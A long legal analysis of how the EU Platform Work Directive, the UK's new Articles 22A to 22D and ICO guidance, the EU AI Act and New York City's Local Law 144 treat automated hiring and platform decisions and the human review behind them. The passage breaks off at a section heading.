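The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, avoids much of the dispute over what "solely" means. It defines automated decision-making systems as those used to "take or support" decisions that significantly affect people performing platform work. These decisions include recruitment, pay, access to assignments and the closure of accounts. Each member state must write the directive's rules into its own law.

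Because Uber interviewed one driver, the decision about that driver fell outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and the driver lost the right to an explanation of the logic. Under the Directive, a driver in the same position could demand an explanation and a review, because the fraud software would still have supported the decision. A platform therefore cannot avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer, however careful the review is.

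Under the wider test, a platform must explain a decision even when a manager reached it independently and only briefly consulted a software rating. This burden is easier to justify for an account closure than for a minor change of shift, but the Directive gives people a right to an explanation of both if the effect is significant.

The Directive also bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about a person's emotional state or private conversations, or to infer health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. These bans cover even systems that only support decisions affecting people "in any manner". Recital 39 states that platforms should not rely on consent to process workers' data.

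### Oversight and decisions reserved for people

Platforms must oversee their automated systems and, at least every two years, evaluate with workers' representatives how individual decisions affect the people who work through the platform. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which may mean changing or abandoning the system.

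The people who carry out this oversight need the competence, training and authority to do it, including the authority to override automated decisions. The Directive also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing the job. This addresses a weakness in a test based on authority alone, because a reviewer with the formal power to overrule the software has little practical freedom to disagree if they fear a reprimand for doing so often.

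A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end someone's contract or account, or any other decision that is equally harmful to them, and overseeing the system is not enough. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for consent or contractual necessity.

The Directive does not define "taken by a human being". Software may still recommend the suspension, and the rules on competence and authority apply to the staff responsible for oversight but do not expressly cover whoever takes the decision. A platform might therefore have an employee approve a long list of suspensions with one click. The Amsterdam judgments give a court good reason to reject that as symbolic, but the legislators could have ruled it out by requiring the person to examine each case.

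### Explanation and review

A person performing platform work can obtain an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must provide it without undue delay and name a contact person competent to discuss the facts and reasons. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

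The worker can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation.

The deadline for correction is two weeks from "the adoption of the decision", which most naturally means the original decision. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier requests a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, but on that reading it should have corrected an unlawful suspension by 15 March. National lawmakers could avoid the problem by specifying when the period starts.

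The right to explanation and review does not apply to "business users" as defined in an earlier EU regulation on online intermediation services, broadly those who offer goods or services to consumers through such services in a commercial or professional capacity. Platforms may try to classify self-employed workers as business users. The requirement that a human make suspension decisions has no such exclusion.

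Data protection authorities enforce these rules where they concern personal data, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. A driver in a dispute like the Uber case could ask the court to order disclosure of records showing what the reviewers did.

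### How the Directive treats job applicants

Recruitment falls within the definition of automated decision-making systems, but applicants do not get all the rights that attach to the definition.

| Rule | Person already working through the platform | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses of data | Protected | Protected from the start of recruitment |
| Information about the systems | By the first working day, and on request | Before recruitment starts |
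| Decision by a human | Required for suspension, termination and equivalent harm | Probably not required |
| Explanation and review | Available, except to business users | Probably not available |

Before the selection procedure begins, the platform must give applicants concise written information about the automated systems it will use. This must cover the kinds of decision the systems take or support, the data they use, and their main parameters with the relative importance of each. A courier applicant might learn, for instance, that the system gives delivery experience twice the weight of weekend availability. Applicants receive this information without asking, and it is more than most job applicants are told about a screening tool. But it is general, and would not tell a rejected courier what score they received or why.

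Whether a rejected applicant can demand an explanation and a review depends on the meaning of "persons performing platform work". Read literally, the phrase excludes rejected applicants, because they have not performed any work for the platform. An applicant could argue that the legislators meant it more broadly, because the definition of automated systems treats recruitment as a decision affecting such persons, and the article on banned data applies to them "from the start of the recruitment or selection procedure".

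The rest of the text supports the narrower reading. The legislators referred expressly to recruitment where they wanted to protect applicants, but the articles on human decisions and review do not mention it. The right to redress covers people whose contract has ended, but the article does not mention people who never obtained one. The recitals mention recruitment when explaining the duty to inform, but omit it from the list of decisions that call for oversight. On balance, a refusal to hire does not carry the same right to review as a suspension or termination, although no court seems to have decided the point.

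A courier's rights could therefore depend on whether the platform checks their documents before or after they start work. If it checks them afterwards, a human must take any decision to close the account. If software runs the same checks before the first delivery, the Directive probably allows it to reject the courier without a human decision. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to that rejection, but the courier would need to show that it was solely automated.

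The two-yearly evaluation may have the same gap. A platform could check whether its software treats existing couriers equally without checking which applicants the software rejected, even though a biased recruitment filter would determine who became a courier.

### Employers outside the Directive

The Directive applies only to digital labour platforms. These are businesses that provide a service at least partly by electronic means and at a customer's request, organise paid work as an essential part of that service, and use automated monitoring or decision-making systems. They can include a company that splits data-labelling jobs among thousands of online workers. A website that only advertises jobs or lists available workers is excluded because it has no significant role in matching a person to a specific task.

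The employer in the invented vacancy therefore has no duties under the Directive. The Directive also does not cover a platform hiring an accountant for its own head office, because the app does not organise that work. If the platform used similar ranking software for couriers and accountants, the Directive would require it to explain the software in advance only to the couriers.

Many people are still within scope. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) estimates that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Platforms cannot avoid the rules by hiring through subcontractors, because member states must give those workers the same level of protection.

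### Late national laws

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed in the keywords of *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Italy, Estonia and Slovakia. They found that about half of the other 24 member states were debating legislation, while France was still drafting its law.

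Germany was also late. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, had called on the government to present a bill before the deadline. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

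The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. National courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can, and the Commission can take a late government to court. But a courier in a country that has not implemented the Directive generally cannot sue a platform for breaching its two-week deadline. The courier can still rely on the GDPR, but would then face the dispute over whether the decision was solely automated.

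### Proposals for all employers

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management that would cover workplaces generally, not only platforms. Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct or assess workers. The Parliament wanted a human to make decisions to start or end employment. Such a rule would cover refusals to hire, which the Platform Work Directive probably leaves to software. The request does not oblige the Commission to propose the law.

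The European Commission's overview *Future of Work in Europe* lists guidance on algorithmic management alongside the Platform Work Directive. Guidance could help employers organise a proper review, but it would not give a rejected applicant a right to one. A binding rule would also need to define the human's task more closely than the Directive does. Otherwise an employer could comply by having a recruiter confirm 650 rejections at once.

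## The United Kingdom's test of meaningful human involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which governed automated decisions, with four new articles, 22A to 22D. These came fully into force on 5 February 2026. They define a solely automated decision by what the human does, but they also give employers much more freedom to make such decisions. They do not apply to decisions made before that date, as the lawyer Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

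### Articles 22A to 22D

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The regulators' rule against token review is now statute, which UK courts must apply, but the Act does not define "meaningful".

Parliament set a much weaker test for the intelligence services in the same section of the Act. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The recruiter in the invented vacancy had that opportunity before rejecting 650 applicants in bulk. Because Parliament worded the test for employers differently, a court has good reason to require more than an unused opportunity to intervene.

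Anyone assessing the human's involvement must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes scoring an applicant's suitability for a job. The Act does not specify how much weight profiling carries. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result. An employer that shows recruiters a score beside each résumé will therefore probably need better evidence of their independent judgement than one that shows them only the résumé.

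| | Original Article 22 | Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "solely automated" | Left to guidelines and courts | No meaningful human involvement |
| Decisions without sensitive data | Prohibited unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | Allowed on almost any lawful basis, with safeguards |
| Decisions using sensitive data | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions |
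| Human intervention on request | Required under the contract and consent exceptions | Required for every significant solely automated decision |

The main change is in the second row. An employer can now reject applicants automatically on the basis of its "legitimate interests", according to the ICO's *Introduction* to its 2026 recruitment report. It no longer has to rely on one of three exceptions, but it must still have a legitimate purpose, show that the processing is necessary for that purpose, and weigh the purpose against applicants' interests.

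Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, with two exceptions. The first applies if the decision rests entirely on data that the applicant has explicitly agreed to let the employer use. Consent covering only a résumé's mention of an illness would not be enough if the software also scored the rest. The second requires a substantial public interest, as well as contractual necessity or legal authority, and probably few private employers could show that ranking résumés serves such an interest. Software that scores whole résumés is therefore still a problem, as it was under the original article, unless the employer removes sensitive details first or properly involves a person.

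Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the employer must give applicants information about the decisions it has taken about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The article does not say that the intervention must be "meaningful", although the Act uses that word when it requires police forces to reconsider certain decisions. An applicant cannot really contest a score if the reviewer just repeats it, so an employer would have only a weak argument that a quick look at the file is enough.

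Ministers could settle such disputes under Article 22D. With the approval of both Houses of Parliament, they can add detail to the safeguards or specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could, for example, set a general rule on whether confirming a ranked list is enough.

### The ICO's draft guidance

The ICO's guidance on the new articles is still a draft. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026, according to ICO (2026). The previous version remains available until the new one is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for "Winter 2026", and on 13 November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still referred to the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the regulator's functions on 30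 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), but it still publishes under the initials ICO.

A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow. Rijo (2026) writes in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO takes such a code into account when it enforces the law and is still gathering material for this one.

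The draft chapter on scope, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision

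California's privacy rules use a similar definition. Most of the ICO's criteria resemble the older European guidelines, but the ICO is more explicit about how to apply them. The human reviewer should meet them for every decision about an individual, so spot checks are not enough. If the recruiter in the invented vacancy had carefully read 65 of the 650 lower-ranked files, the other 585 rejections would still have been solely automated.

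The person must also act before the employer applies the decision. If a recruiter reinstates an applicant after the rejection email has gone out, the original rejection is still automated. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either, because the designer never considers an individual applicant. The ICO advises employers to record how the person took part.

Like the European guidelines, the draft sets no minimum reading time. The ICO's recruitment report includes an example in which it accepts that involvement is meaningful because a recruiter goes through all the scores and interview responses, can also consult CVs, and then decides on each candidate. That recruiter might still agree with the software almost every time, and under the SCHUFA ruling the score itself could then be the decision. UK courts may consider that ruling but need not follow it, and the ICO's example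 focuses on what the recruiter did after receiving the score.

Some rejections fall outside the test because the ICO does not regard them as decisions. The ICO's *Key findings* takes this view of "kill questions", its term for yes-or-no knockout questions, reasoning that the software only enforces a fixed rule and does not evaluate the person. But an employer cannot assume that every simple filter is exempt, because the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) says a system need not be complex to make automated decisions. On the ICO's view, the 300 applicants who failed the knockout questions in the invented vacancy would have no right to human intervention under Article 22C.

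### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO first audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools, with their agreement, and published the results in October 2024. It advised recruiters not to let inaccurate AI make decisions alone, according to *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report*, an analysis by the barristers' chambers Cloisters. The ICO also warned that employers could use suitability scores to make decisions, even though many suppliers had not designed or marketed their tools for that.

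The ICO then contacted 37 employers during 2025 that seemed likely to use automated recruitment tools. It met 16 of them online and corresponded with the other 21. Most thought they were unlikely to be making solely automated decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 (43%) probably were. All the employers in that 43% agreed to act on its recommendations.

This percentage does not show how common the practice is among UK employers, because the ICO chose organisations partly from case studies on suppliers' websites and from privacy notices that suggested automated decisions. It also relied on what employers chose to show it, so it may have missed some automated decisions. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's March 2026 report, describes the work as voluntary engagement rather than an audit or investigation.

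The ICO's findings are useful evidence of how human review fails. Employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers looked at scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. But employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

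The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who receives candidates marked red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the red rejections as solely automated, although the manager made each one and had access to the candidate's answers. An employer therefore cannot claim meaningful human involvement for a whole hiring stage just because its managers carefully considered the candidates they advanced.

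High application volumes help to explain such habits. The ICO describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Spending five minutes reading each one would take about 830 hours. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells background checks, so its survey is weaker evidence than the ICO's own work.

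Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* warns that many employers will have assumed they are covered because a recruiter reviews a shortlist at some point. Because these employers believed a person had made the decision, they did not give rejected applicants the safeguards for automated decisions. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* reports that only two employers offered human intervention to review a recruitment decision, and they offered it as a general way to settle disputes. Another employer told candidates by email about their right to human intervention but had no process for handling requests.

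Employers almost always said that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision. The ICO could not explain why, but one plausible reason is that employers inform candidates poorly. The ICO itself, however, tells applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that they can ask for a person to review the decision.

### Whether the reform encourages human review

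Supporters of the new definition can argue that it makes nominal review harder to defend, because an employer can no longer claim that any click by a recruiter takes a rejection outside the rules. The practical change may be modest, since the ICO had already rejected rubber-stamping under the old law and regards the new wording as a clarification. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* also treats the demand for active involvement as a continuation of earlier guidance. But an applicant who sues can now rely on the statute itself.

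The opposing view is that employers have lost their main legal reason to involve a person. Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* says it gives businesses "new strategic opportunities" to automate decisions. The government partly intended this. It thought the old rules were too complex and wanted to remove unnecessary hurdles while keeping robust safeguards, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The ICO also says employers may choose between meaningful involvement and automation with safeguards.

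In the invented vacancy, automated rejection would take less staff time than meaningful human involvement. If the employer admitted that software had rejected the 650 lower-ranked applicants, it would have to inform them all and review the cases of those who objected. Software could produce most of the notices. If ten applicants asked for review and each case took half an hour, the recruiter would spend five hours on reviews, compared with 54 hours reading all 650 applications. An employer that wanted only to comply in the least time would choose automation, unless the software used sensitive data.

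That choice would not necessarily leave applicants worse off. Those whom a recruiter used to reject in bulk, without really reviewing them, would gain an explanation and a way to obtain a real review. Applicants to an employer that used to read every file would lose a valuable review. The ICO's findings suggest that, at least among employers already using these tools, low-scoring candidates often received little human review. Openly automated rejection would be better for them if the safeguards worked.

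The definition therefore seems more likely to make employers acknowledge that their decisions are automated than to make them read more applications. There is little direct evidence yet, because the ICO finished gathering evidence from employers in January 2026, before the new articles took effect. It would help to know how many of the 16 employers responded by adding real human review and how many kept the automation and added safeguards.

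The case for automation with safeguards also depends on enforcement, since an employer that ignores requests for review saves those five hours too. In June 2026, critics threatened the ICO with legal action and accused it of "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). If the critics are right, a rejected applicant whose employer never replies may have to go to court to get a person to read the application.

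## The EU AI Act's oversight duties for hiring systems

Article 22 of the GDPR and its UK replacement no longer protect an applicant once a person is properly involved in the decision. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the hiring software itself, so an employer cannot avoid the Act's duties by adding recruiters to the process. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which is usually the employer.

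Most of the duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

### Why hiring systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 4 includes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for targeting job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Whether a system is covered depends on its intended purpose, as the provider defines it.

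A hiring system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, says that human involvement has "no effect" on the classification because it cannot change what a system is for. For example, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk if its rankings are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though the recruiters remain free to override it. The model in the invented vacancy would therefore be high-risk whether the recruiter opened 50 files or all 700. The guidelines were still a draft when the law firm Paul, Weiss reviewed the July amendments in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and even a final version would not bind courts.

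Under the draft, point 4 applies broadly. Recruitment starts before anyone applies, so a tool that searches social media for possible candidates is high-risk. Targeted advertising is also covered because it affects who learns of a vacancy, but choosing where to advertise based on a website's content, without using data about its visitors, is not. Tools that applicants use for themselves, such as software that tailors a CV to a vacancy, are not covered either. Knockout questions may also be excluded, because the Act covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system.

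An employer can create a high-risk system without buying one, for example when a recruiter pastes 700 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best 50. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the user then determines the system's intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. These duties are much heavier than a deployer's and include technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The chatbot's original provider must normally help, but under the amended article it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignored such a term could therefore lack the information it needs to meet its new duties.

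### The Article 6(3) exemption

Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III if it meets at least one of four conditions. The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly because the exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence a decision. A provider apparently cannot qualify by arguing only that its product poses little risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

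**A narrow procedural task** rearranges information without judging it. Examples include scheduling interviews and checking an applicant's bar membership against the official register to return "confirmed" or "not confirmed". Scoring applications and labeling documents as more or less useful do not qualify.

**Improving completed human work** means refining a result that a person has already reached. For example, software could correct the wording of a recruiter's finished assessment. If it proposed a substantially different shortlist, it would be replacing the recruiter's work.

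**Detecting decision-making patterns** covers software that compares completed human decisions with earlier ones. An employer could use it to check anonymised records of past hiring for inconsistencies. The software must not replace or influence a completed assessment without "proper human review", which the Commission says must be meaningful and comprehensive. The quality of review therefore affects how the software is classified, but only where a person has already assessed the applicant.

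**A preparatory task**, such as indexing files, comes before the assessment and has very little effect on it. Software may also give a recruiter general information, such as the employer's hiring rules, but it may not recommend or evaluate a particular applicant.

A provider can cite the human's role as evidence that the software's task is procedural or preparatory, but requiring someone to approve the output is not enough on its own to obtain the exemption.

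An Annex III system that profiles people, as the GDPR defines profiling, is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption and even if the people it profiles are recruiters. In one of the draft's examples, software that detects unusual hiring decisions loses the exemption because it also evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics.

### Whether a CV ranker or summariser is preparatory

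Under the draft, ranking applicants is part of the assessment because it evaluates each of them for a particular vacancy. It is also profiling because it does this by judging personal data. A vendor therefore can't call ranking preparatory just because a recruiter still reads CVs and chooses whom to interview.

Summarisers are harder to classify, and the European Commission's hiring examples do not include one. The closest exempt tool organises information from CVs in a searchable database. A summariser that copies every job title, date and qualification into a standard template does much the same. But selecting the experience most relevant to the vacancy requires a judgement about which facts matter, and a recruiter who reads only the summary will not see what was left out. Describing an applicant as having "strong leadership experience" is also an evaluation, even without a score.

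| Tool | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk | Evaluates and profiles them |
| Finds candidates online and shortlists them | High-risk | Determines whom recruiters consider |
| Organises CV data in a searchable database | Exempt | Does not assess applicants |
| Summarises every CV in a neutral template | Probably exempt | Rearranges facts |
| Summarises an applicant's fit for the vacancy | Probably high-risk | Selects and judges facts |

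The searchable database may be the more useful loophole. A recruiter could search it for a particular skill and city, read the 40 results and reject everyone else. The search would have filtered the applicants, much as the Barcelona platform did when it returned only matching profiles. The Commission classifies a sourcing tool as high-risk when it matches profiles to a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist, but does not explain how many search features a database can have before it becomes one.

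Dividing the software into modules is less likely to secure the exemption. If a parser, a matching model and a sorting tool together influence the decision, they count as one system under the draft, even if the parser alone would qualify for the exemption. A module can keep the exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence individual cases.

### Self-assessment and registration

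The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. Before selling the system, it must document the intended purpose, the exemption condition it relies on and why the system does not profile people. It must also register the system in an EU database. National authorities can request this documentation and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

The Omnibus kept the registration requirement, but providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for claiming the exemption or list the member states where the system is available. An applicant who finds the entry can still see which condition the provider relied on, but not why the provider thought the system met it.

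The exemption removes the employer's high-risk duties as well as the provider's. An employer that buys a wrongly exempted summariser might use it without assigning anyone to oversee it or telling applicants about it. Applicants could complain to a national authority, but they would first have to find out that the employer used the tool.

### What Article 14 requires of the design

The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

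- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure

In the hypothetical vacancy, the recruiter would need enough information to interpret an applicant's score of 38 and a way to reinstate that applicant. The stop button might halt automatic rejection emails.

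Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only that people can remain aware of it. A provider could plausibly comply by supplying training material and putting a warning beside each score. The article does not expressly require the provider to hide the score until the recruiter has read the CV, or to measure how often recruiters disagree with the software. Experiments can test whether awareness is enough to counter the bias.

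Technical standards may eventually add detail. The Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if it conforms to the relevant harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

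### What Article 26 requires of the employer

The employer must use the system according to the provider's instructions, monitor how it works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the employer has reason to believe the system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, the employer must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Public bodies such as Barcelona Activa must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the system, but most private employers need not.

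The European guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR also call for competence and authority, but in the person who reviews a decision. Article 26 of the AI Act requires them of the person who oversees the system, who could be an HR manager who never opens an application. The Act leaves employers free to organise their staff for this oversight.

Recruiters who use the scores without overseeing the system are covered by a weaker rule on AI literacy, which already applies. Since the Omnibus, employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee a specific level.

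The employer must keep any automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. These logs could help an applicant show how the software ranked them. They are less likely to show that a recruiter's review was only nominal, because the Act does not require a hiring system to record whether a recruiter opened each file. An applicant who complains after more than six months may find that the employer has deleted the logs.

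### Notice and the right to an explanation

Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. External applicants are not yet workers, but a separate rule entitles them to know that a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. An employer must therefore notify them even if a recruiter has the final say. The notice need not disclose the applicant's score, and the rule does not expressly require employers to notify applicants before they apply.

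Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output, have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination should be able to meet the last condition.

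The right to an explanation under Article 86 can cover cases like that of the Uber driver who could not get one under the GDPR because a person had intervened. Even genuine intervention would not defeat a similar request under Article 86 if the decision was still based on the software's output. An employer might argue that the recruiter ignored the score and decided independently, but that would be hard to claim for the 650 applicants rejected in bulk.

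An employer explaining the decision honestly would tell one of the 650 that the software ranked them below 50th and that nobody opened their file. The applicant could then use this explanation as evidence that the rejection was solely automated under the GDPR. Article 86 gives no right to a new decision or a human review, and sets no deadline for the explanation. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

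### No duty to examine each rejection

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require someone to be able to intervene, but they do not require anyone to approve each rejection or read the application behind it. The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) overstated these duties when it reported that the Act would not let an AI system make a final hiring decision without a qualified human.

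When software identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify the match separately before the deployer acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for hiring, so it is hard to argue that the general duty of oversight already requires a person to check each hiring decision.

The Act also does not specify what share of applications the overseer must review. In the invented vacancy, reviewing 1% of the 650 lower-ranked applications would mean reading six or seven. Reading none might also be lawful if the provider's instructions did not require the overseer to read any. A provider could require regular sampling, which the employer would then have to carry out, but it might lose customers to a rival whose instructions required less work.

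There is a good argument for overseeing the whole system rather than each decision. A recruiter cannot tell from one rejected CV that the software selects women at three-quarters of the rate for men, but could find this out by comparing results across ten vacancies. But the overseer has to look for the difference, and Article 26 does not specify which results to compare or how often. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and these guidelines could recommend such checks.

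Complying with the AI Act would not make the bulk rejections lawful under Article 22 of the GDPR, which also applies. The two laws work best together when one person examines individual cases and another watches the system for patterns, although neither law requires employers to divide the work this way.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* reports that legislators reached a political agreement on 7 May to postpone them. The Parliament approved the change on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the text in the Official Journal. The change was published there on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The legislators justified the delay by citing late technical standards and member states that had not set up the necessary authorities in time.

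Articles 6, 14 and 26 will apply to the systems listed in Annex III, including hiring systems, from 2 December 2027, which is 16 months later than planned.

Many hiring systems will remain outside the rules even after that date. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system already on the market only if the system's design changes significantly from then on. According to a recital, the date of the first sale applies to all later units of the same type and model. If a vendor first sells a ranking tool in November 2027, an employer could buy the same tool in 2029 without taking on the oversight duties, as long as its design has not changed significantly.

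This rule suits machines better than hiring software, which vendors often run online and update continually. Replacing a keyword filter with a language model would almost certainly be a significant change. A series of small adjustments to a scoring model is harder to classify, and the Omnibus does not define "significant change". Vendors have a reason to launch products before the deadline and to describe later updates as minor. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

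The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is not formally delayed. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in another chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, as has the article on registration. An applicant could argue that employers must already explain decisions based on high-risk systems. The employer has the stronger argument, because the rule that classifies hiring systems as high-risk does not yet apply, and Article 111 exempts operators of existing systems from almost the whole Act, including Article 86. On that reading, someone rejected in 2029 by a private employer using a system from 2027 that has not been changed would have no right to an explanation under the Act.

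## New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish statistics about the results of their hiring software, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates how people oversee such software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. It covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs) and does not require a person to review any application. Human involvement matters only in determining whether the law applies, because an employer can avoid the law by giving enough weight to factors other than the software's output.

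### An audit, a summary and a notice

*Local Law 144 of 2021* (New York City Council, 2021) prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must name the job qualifications or characteristics that the tool will assess.

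The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules for the audit, which appear in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, here called the impact ratio, for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If a tool scores candidates, the auditor replaces the share selected with the share who scored above the median:

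impact ratio = (share of the group above the median) / (share of the highest-scoring group above the median)

Comparing how many men and women score above the median can miss differences further up the list. In the invented vacancy, the software scored 400 men and 300 women, so about 350 people were above the median. If 205 of them were men and 145 were women, 51% of the men and 48% of the women would be above the median, and the employer would have to publish an impact ratio of 0.94 for women. The recruiter opened only the top 50 files, where the women's ratio was 0.75, but the employer would never have to calculate that figure.

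A bad audit result has no consequences under Local Law 144. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, states that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, at the risk of a lawsuit under those other laws.

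According to the FAQ, the law also does not apply to software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because the people it reaches have not yet applied for a specific position. By contrast, the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act treat similar tools as high-risk.

### Whether candidates can opt out

Summaries of the law disagree on whether a candidate can insist on a different selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" by requesting an alternative process or a reasonable accommodation. This reading probably comes from the statute, which requires notice that will "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation".

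Candidates have a right to request an alternative, but nothing in the final rule "requires an employer or employment agency to provide an alternative selection process". The notice must explain how to request one "if available". The FAQ mentions only instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation under other laws. An employer may therefore refuse a request unless another law, such as one protecting disabled applicants, requires an accommodation.

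At least one person who commented on the first draft of the rule asked why employers would have to explain how to request an alternative that they need not provide. The words "if available" in the final rule make the instructions less misleading, but employers still need not provide an alternative. Even an employer that agrees to one need not have a person read the application, because the rule does not specify what the alternative should be. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that candidates can always opt out by not applying for the job.

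### How the city narrowed the definition

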